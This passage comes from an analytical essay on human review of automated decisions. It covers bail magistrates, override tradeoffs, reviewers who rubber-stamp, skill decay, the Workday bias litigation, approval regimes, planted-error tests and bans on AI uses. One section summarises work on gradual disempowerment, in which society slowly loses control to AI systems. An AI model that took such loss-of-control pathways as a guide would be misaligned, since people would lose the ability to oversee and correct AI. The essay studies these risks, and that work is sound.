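That figure is less damning than it sounds, because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a rule that always refused would have matched most of their decisions. A person is most likely to add something in the cases that the researchers set aside, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's total. When the researchers read the records for a sample of these, every one involved a data error, charges from outside the county that were missing from the data, or some detail particular to the case.

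The magistrates were also inconsistent. Each ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. A defendant may get individual attention and still get a result that depends on which magistrate hears the case. Binns anticipates a related problem, that some people may receive human judgement while others do not. The recruiter who reads only the top 100 files creates this problem, because the applicants ranked lower need individual justice more but don't get it.

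Huq and Binns are closer than their conclusions suggest. Green accepts both positions. He thinks a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, but that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement. Huq himself excludes morally charged decisions. The remaining dispute is over how many decisions are morally charged. A single score can combine a prediction that involves little moral judgement, such as whether a graduate will stay for two years, with a decision that involves a good deal, such as whether to hold an illness against her.

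### Dignity and the assumption that humans are better

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people perceive algorithmic decisions. Participants raised concerns about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity, and some thought that basing an important decision on past data was unfair in itself.

Huq doubts that such feelings can support a right. A claimant may feel more humiliated when an official spends a few minutes airing and ranking her failings than when she fills in a form for a machine. He also expects that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation. He is probably right about the feelings, but respect may require things that don't depend on how anyone feels. If a claimant gives a reason why the office should not cut her payments, it owes her an answer, even if she would have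 been content without one, and a hurried official who never answers fails her as badly as a machine would.

In their Verfassungsblog essay, Schwemer and Koivisto argue that EU technology law rests on a "naïve" belief in human exceptionalism. In their view, lawmakers trust people because human failings are at least familiar, so the law may protect bad practices because they are human and overlook improvements from well-designed automation. They ask why a human is necessary at all, and what benchmark, such as error rates, could show that one is.

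Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions whether or not a human would have made better ones. That is a fair criticism if the aim is accuracy. It is less convincing if the aim is to have someone answer for the decision, because a claimant can question an official, and a court can call the official as a witness, however well the official predicts. However, an official who did not choose the system may end up taking the blame for it.

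### If every override cost lives

Suppose a hospital's system makes fewer diagnostic errors than any doctor. Doctors override it 1,000 times a year. These overrides save ten lives but cause 30 deaths. The hospital is considering a ban on overrides.

The ban would save 20 lives a year on balance, but the ten patients whom doctors would have saved would die. A law could protect them only if someone could identify them in advance. *Right to Be an Exception* suggests that a doctor might try to do this by ruling out that a patient is exceptional before treating them like the average of similar earlier patients. Suppose eight of the ten successful overrides, but only three of the 30 fatal ones, involved rare diseases missing from the training data. Allowing overrides for those diseases alone would then save five more lives a year than a complete ban.

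The other aims don't require letting a doctor override the system's diagnosis. A doctor can explain the diagnosis, listen to the patient and ask which risks she is willing to take, and the hospital can be held responsible for mistakes. The law could require all of this. It could also let a patient choose a doctor's diagnosis over the system's, since she would mainly be risking her own life. That reason would not justify letting a doctor give one patient a liver that the system had assigned to another.

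In this hospital, a law requiring doctors to decide every case would result in 20 more deaths a year, and other duties could secure most of what it would protect.

### If every official agreed

Suppose 100 officials in a welfare office decide 50,000 claims a year with advice from an AI system. Each official reads the whole file, hears the claimant, gives reasons for the decision and is free to disagree with the system. In five years, none of them has departed from its advice.

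These officials meet any legal standard of meaningful human involvement, and claimants get attention, answers and respect. But the officials always agree with the system, so the outcomes are the same as if it had decided alone. This does not show that the officials are unnecessary, because they may agree for either of two reasons. The advice may have been sound every time, and they would reject a bad recommendation. Or they may have learned what a good claim looks like from years of working with the system, and would sincerely find reasons for almost anything it advised.

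A software update could help show which is true. Suppose the supplier gives more weight to irregular income, and the system now recommends refusing 12% of claims instead of 8%, although neither the law nor the claimants have changed. If the officials' refusals also rise to 12%, they are refusing people they would have approved a month earlier, and the supplier has in effect changed welfare policy. Requiring officials to consider each case could not restore their control, because they already do so.

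Agreement has benefits too. If the officials used to differ as much as the Harris County magistrates, claimants who would have been assigned a harsh one are better off. But a harsh official affects only her 500 claimants a year, while a mistake in the system affects everyone, and there are no differing decisions to expose it.

### Skills that fade

Officials who never disagree with an automated system's recommendations get little practice at doing so. Green reports that scholars worry about automation reducing expertise in public agencies, although he doesn't present this as a measured effect.

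If people lose skill when they leave decisions to machines, the comparison between the two changes over time. Suppose a hospital's doctors, working alone, misdiagnose 50 patients in 1,000 and an AI system misdiagnoses 30. After ten years without practice, the doctors misdiagnose 80. The system's lead has grown from 20 errors to 50, although it has not improved, and the case for letting doctors decide looks weaker. But when the system breaks down or a new disease appears, patients depend on doctors who are less skilled at diagnosis than their predecessors were.

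A law could require doctors to keep practising diagnosis without the system. If they diagnosed 5% of patients unaided, the hospital would make about one extra error per 1,000 patients. Even if this fully preserved their skill, it would reduce total errors only if the system were unavailable for more than about 12 days a year. A safer rule would have doctors record their own diagnosis for those patients and then follow the system's. This would take time but cause no deaths, and a growing gap between the two sets of diagnoses could be a sign that something had changed.

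### Losing influence one lawful step at a time

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from single offices to whole societies. They argue that people could lose influence over the systems that run a society through ordinary trends and incentives alone, without hostile AI or a single transformative advance. They add that the eventual result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

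The welfare office is an example of how this might begin. Officials overrule 10% of the system's advice in the early years but only 2% later, so the office stops hiring experienced staff. It then redesigns the claim form around the data the system uses, and eventually the legislature rewrites the eligibility rules in terms the system can measure. A court would probably find each of these steps lawful.

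*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly finds no single agent or defining event behind a gradual loss of control. It models an economic route, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the response to this risk would have to come downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

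*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of catastrophe, because progress could stall or governments could interrupt it. It is weaker against the early steps, because the welfare office could lose its experienced staff even if its software never improved.

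One could also reply that people can delegate decisions without losing influence over them. Legislatures have long left decisions to experts whose work they could not do themselves, and they keep their influence as long as they set the aims and can take the task back. They could take it back from a machine only if someone still knew how to do the work, so the loss of skill is a problem for legislatures as well as for individual offices.

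Law can still help when each step is lawful. Fishing quotas, for example, limit the total catch even though no single boat could empty the sea. Kulveit and colleagues call for comprehensive regulation, international coordination and more research. Their argument counts against rules that assess each decision separately. A legislature could instead require the welfare office to decide a random 5% of claims each year without the system's advice. Those 2,500 claims, or 25 for each official, would be enough to estimate the office's own refusal rate to within about one percentage point and to see whether it was drifting towards the system's.

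## Rules that hold the organisation responsible instead

A rule that makes a reviewer responsible for each decision also makes her the obvious person to blame when a decision is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even if that person controlled very little of what happened, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

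One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control within minutes. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and had to take over just as the sensors failed. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed that arrangement.

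The graduate recruiter is in a similar position. Her employer chose the system, set the cutoff at 100 candidates and gave her 72 seconds per application, but her name is on all the rejections, including any that turn out to be unfair.

### Blaming the detective

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", even though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer.

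Suppose such a system produces 100 matches, of which 96 are wrong. A detective discards 95% of the wrong matches and keeps all four of the right ones. He is left with about five innocent people and four guilty ones, so more than half of the people he pursues are innocent even though he did his job well. The officers in Detroit could have investigated more thoroughly, but their superiors had chosen a tool that left them very little room for error.

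Green uses cases like this to argue more broadly that requiring human oversight reassures the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and moves responsibility from the leaders who adopted the system to the staff who operate it. He says that if officials trust a tool so little that they want staff to override it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

That goes too far as a general rule, because the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment improved on a system that was already good. Green is more persuasive about organisations that have never checked whether their reviewers can improve on the system's decisions, and about systems that would be unjust even if they were accurate. He would still hold operators partly responsible, judging them by what their employer could reasonably expect of them.

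Legislators can avoid the problem by placing duties on the organisation. Some of these duties already exist, and according to the second version of the argument for regulation, they are enough.

### Suing the company behind the software

American law sometimes lets a job applicant prove discrimination without showing that anyone intended it. Under the rule on disparate impact, she can identify a specific employment practice and show that it causes a statistical disadvantage for a protected group. The employer can then try to justify the practice as necessary for the job. The test is the same whether a recruiter or a program rejected her.

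Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, is using this rule against Workday, whose software thousands of organisations use to manage staff and recruitment. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he claims that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with companies that use Workday's screening features, and that he was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023 rather than suing the employers.

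In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the central claim to proceed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that she treated Workday as a possible agent of its customers because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional employer task of rejecting applicants. She declined to draw an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers". Before the hearing she had asked the lawyers who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a program that rejected everyone from historically Black colleges. Without the agency rule, nobody might have been liable, since the employer might not know and the vendor is not the employer.

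Lin ruled only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could amount to unlawful discrimination. She dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but allowed him to revive it if he found evidence.

In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined.

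Workday also lost most of the later rulings. Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not cover job applicants, HR Dive reports. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, including for people who live and apply for jobs outside the state, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. She also let proceed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to screen out people with disabilities. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

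In September, the applicants asked to bring their claims as nationwide classes, which could include millions of people. They argue that the case is too expensive and complex for individuals to bring alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse the classes and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) explains that members of the age group could still sue individually if Workday succeeds. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

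Workday's defence depends on whether people or software made the hiring decisions, a question that existing law was supposed to make irrelevant. Workday is liable as an agent only if employers delegated hiring to it, so it benefits from showing that people decided. Its spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that customers keep full control of hiring and that its tools have "human oversight at their core". An employer could not avoid liability by showing that its own recruiters made the decisions, but Mobley would have to sue more than 100 employers to hold them all responsible in this way.

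### What the statistics can prove

*The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, summarises the applicants' evidence. Their experts say that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and rejections of women by more than 15. They also point to rejections that arrived at night or at weekends, soon after people applied. The timing suggests automation, although an employer can also schedule emails.

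A gap of 18 standard deviations practically rules out chance, but it isn't necessarily a large disparity. If a million people from each of two groups applied and 10% of the first group got through, a gap that size would mean that about 9.25% of the second group did. Under the usual American rule of thumb, a disparity is worth investigating when one group's rate is below four-fifths of the other's, which here would be 8%. With smaller groups, the same 18 standard deviations would mean a much larger gap in rates.

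Workday says the applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a biased feature would change who gets rejected but not how many. An employer with 1,000 applicants and 100 interview places rejects 900 people with or without the software, so people who applied to both kinds of employer would mostly be rejected by both.

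A better test would compare the people an employer selected before and after it switched a feature on. If the share of Black applicants it selected fell then, and the applicants and jobs were otherwise similar, the feature would be the likely cause. But this test requires data on each applicant's characteristics. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, that their expert therefore did not analyse age, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation.

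Applicants now get less help from the federal government as well. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported Mobley in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact as little priority as possible, and the EEOC later decided to drop such cases, according to Carrier Management (2025). Colosimo reports in *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* that the agency's June 2026 plan focuses on intentional discrimination instead. Private plaintiffs who notice a pattern can still use the disparate impact rule, as Mobley does.

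Because the law applies no matter who or what made the decision, courts can also leave the AI system unexamined. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

### When a government agency decides

Administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, also binds the organisation. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr considered four main obstacles and argued that American administrative law can accommodate machine learning, even when an agency fully automates a decision.

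Congress may not hand over its power without guidance, and the Constitution limits how far an agency can delegate its own. Coglianese and Lehr argued that algorithms can fit within these limits because people still choose the goal an algorithm pursues, and must state it precisely enough for a computer to follow. In due process cases, courts weigh a person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government, so accuracy may count in a system's favour. The constitutional guarantee of equal treatment generally forbids only intentional discrimination, which is hard to show in an algorithm. Agencies must also give reasons for their decisions, which they could do by disclosing a system's goal, data and test results without explaining every calculation.

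Most of this is persuasive on whether agencies may use machine learning, but it is less reassuring for people whose benefits an agency stops. For instance, the system satisfies the equal-treatment rule partly because the rule prohibits so little. Green cites other legal scholars who are more worried about due process, because people often receive no notice of an automated decision and cannot inspect or challenge it. Even when existing law requires an agency to give someone a hearing, the agency's system can make that hearing useless.

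Courts can sometimes stop a whole system. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people for fraud investigation, violated the right to private life. Officials still decided whether to penalise anyone, but the claimants did not have to show that an official had followed a flag without thinking.

### Harms that break no rule

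An employer can treat someone badly without breaking any existing duty. If the graduate system marks candidates down because it misreads an unusual CV layout, discrimination law does not help them, since the layout has nothing to do with race, sex, age or disability. Employers are generally free to reject people for poor reasons.

This matters more when many employers buy the same software. Suppose 10,000 strong candidates each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of strong candidates. If the employers' recruiters make independent mistakes, only about three candidates will be rejected by all five. If all five employers follow the same score, 2,000 will. There are 10,000 wrong rejections in both cases, but with the shared score they all fall on the same 2,000 people. No single employer could fix this, and probably none has broken the law.

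Where there is a duty, the provider and the deployer may each say the other is responsible. Workday says two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. A rejected applicant has to work out whether the fault lay in the training data, the settings or the recruiter before she knows whom to blame, and the companies hold all the evidence.

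The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The claimant would generally still have had to prove the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

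People harmed by decision support may have lost little. Wilson and colleagues point out in *Humanwashing* that the directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave organisations another reason to claim they had a human in the loop. The graduate rejected on a recruiter's signature would probably have had no claim under the directive. Citizens' groups had also complained that it still left claimants too heavy a burden of proving causation.

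The EU's revised law on defective products covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people mainly for death, injury, and damage to property or data, and missing out on a job doesn't fall into any of these categories.

Existing law therefore works best when the harm is discrimination and someone has the data to show it. For other harms, it would help to require the organisation to provide evidence before it uses a system.

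### Permission before use

Green proposes institutional oversight, in which a government agency must justify a system and get approval before using it for important decisions. For example, a city council that wanted to use the graduate system for its own recruitment would first have to answer two questions in a written report.

The council would first decide whether the system should have any part in the decision. It would check that no law or "red line" forbids this use, then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. Green considers a system trustworthy if it makes accurate and fair predictions in rigorous tests on the task in question, predicts something that can be measured properly, and is open to inspection. The more serious an error would be, the stronger the evidence must be. The table adds an example to each of his four combinations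 of discretion and trustworthiness.

| Need for discretion | Trustworthiness | Who should decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | People, unless research shows that the system helps | Predicting which recruits will stay two years, with a model built on 50 past recruits |
| High | Low | People alone | Judging whether illness explains poor marks, with a secret model |
| Low | High | Mainly the system | Finding defective water pipes with a well-tested model |
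| High | High | People, unless research shows that the system helps | Deciding on bail with a well-tested risk score |

The graduate scheme probably needs considerable discretion. The council would also struggle to show that the system is trustworthy, because it knows how the people it hired performed but not how those it didn't hire would have performed. People would therefore decide by default, and the council would need evidence that the system improves their decisions.

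The second part of the report provides that evidence. Green wants developers to start with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then study the professionals who will use the system. The council would have to show that recruiters decide better with the system than without it, and that they can do the checking the council expects of them. It would also have to say how it will monitor the recruiters afterwards, for example by tracking whether they override the system more often for some racial groups.

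Suppose recruiters alone make the right decision on 80% of applications, and the council wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 85%. It would need about 900 decisions with the system and 900 without. At five minutes each, that is 150 hours, almost twice as long as reading all 1,000 applications in one year's scheme. The study would make sense only if the council planned to use the system for several years or shared the work with others. The results of a shared study might not hold everywhere, though, because people's responses to a system depend on local details, as Green notes.

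The council would then publish the report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the council used the system. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the City Council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. A department publishes a report on how it would use the technology, and the councillors discuss it at a public meeting before they vote. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded to them, and courts can check whether it has done so.

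These examples show that governments can run such a process, but not that it leads to better decisions. Green calls real public participation an open challenge. In 2022, he found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before using the algorithms.

The strongest objection is that the approving body may rubber-stamp too. Councillors rely on a report from the department that wants the system, much as a recruiter relies on a summary from the software. They may lack the expertise to question the report, and they have many other things to vote on.

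Still, councillors have some advantages over a recruiter who has 72 seconds to decide. They can spend weeks on one decision that affects thousands of people, and see patterns that aren't visible in a single application. Outsiders can read the same report and object. An independent evaluator would help, as would an expiry date that forced the department to return with results. The leaders who asked for the system would also find it harder to blame a recruiter if it did harm.

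Green designed the process for public agencies, but private employers do not answer to voters. A regulator could approve their systems, but it would need a large staff. Germany offers a partial alternative. A company's works council, which its employees elect, must agree to the guidelines for selecting recruits, including any drawn up with AI. However, a works council represents current employees, whose interests may differ from those of the 900 applicants the company rejected.

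### A required detection rate

A legislator could also let an employer rely on human review only if its reviewers catch enough planted errors. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that the weapon was not real.

In the graduate scheme, the software could test the recruiter by secretly moving some of the 100 recommended candidates below the cutoff. If the recruiter missed one, the software would restore that candidate before any emails went out. A recruiter who reads only the top 100 would fail because they would never see the moved candidates. The test would add almost no work for a recruiter who reads every file, whereas a separate test on old applications takes many hours.

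Suppose the law requires a recruiter to catch at least 40 of 50 planted errors. A recruiter who normally catches 90% of such errors would pass 99% of the time, one who catches 80% would pass 58% of the time, and one who catches 70% would pass 8% of the time. The test separates good reviewers from bad ones fairly well, but the result is largely chance for anyone who normally catches about 80%. Combining the results of several recruiters would make the test more reliable.

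The law would also need to limit mistaken overrides, since a recruiter who overrode every recommendation would catch every error. If the system is right in 960 of 1,000 cases, a recruiter who catches 80% of its errors corrects 32 decisions, and would do net harm by overturning more than 32 (3.3%) of the correct recommendations. The limit would have to become stricter as systems improve.

Regularly planting errors may itself make recruiters more alert to real ones, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

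The main weakness of this method is that inspectors can plant only errors they already understand. A strong candidate moved to the bottom of the list is easy to recognise. Inspectors cannot plant a slight preference for men spread over hundreds of close cases, so a recruiter might pass the test while approving a discriminatory list. The employer would still need to test the system's results as a whole.

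The penalty should also fall on the employer. If a failed test led only to the recruiter's dismissal, she would again be a moral crumple zone, and her successor would still have only 72 seconds per file. A better rule would stop the employer from relying on human review until it had changed the workload, the training or the system.

### Keeping AI out of some decisions

Legislators can also ban AI from a decision. In 2021, 62 civil society organisations asked the EU to set red lines, and singled out biometric mass surveillance, border and migration control, social scoring, predictive policing and risk assessment in criminal justice. Green supports bans on police facial recognition and predictive policing, like those several American jurisdictions had already passed. He thinks these uses violate basic rights and that more accurate systems might do even more harm.

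The case for a ban rests mostly on this moral argument rather than on experiments. A ban also has a practical advantage, because an inspector can more easily find out whether a police force uses facial recognition than whether a detective seriously considered a match.

Banning a system means losing whatever it does well, as Flint found when it stopped using its model for water pipes. The replacement can also be worse than the AI. If the graduate employer could not use the scoring system and still gave its recruiter only 20 hours, she might reject everyone below a certain degree grade or read only the first 240 applications. A degree cutoff would be easy to check but might treat unusual candidates more harshly than the software did. A ban on AI in hiring would protect these candidates only if employers also paid recruiters to read more applications.

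That objection is much weaker for uses that are wrong no matter what replaces them. A government that gives up social scoring, for example, does not need another way to rate its citizens' general conduct.

The final version of the EU's AI Act bans several uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, systems that infer emotions at work. Most of the other uses on the organisations' list remain legal under conditions. The Act also bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime, but only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. To enforce that ban, a regulator may have to find out what the officer knew before seeing the score and whether he really assessed the score.
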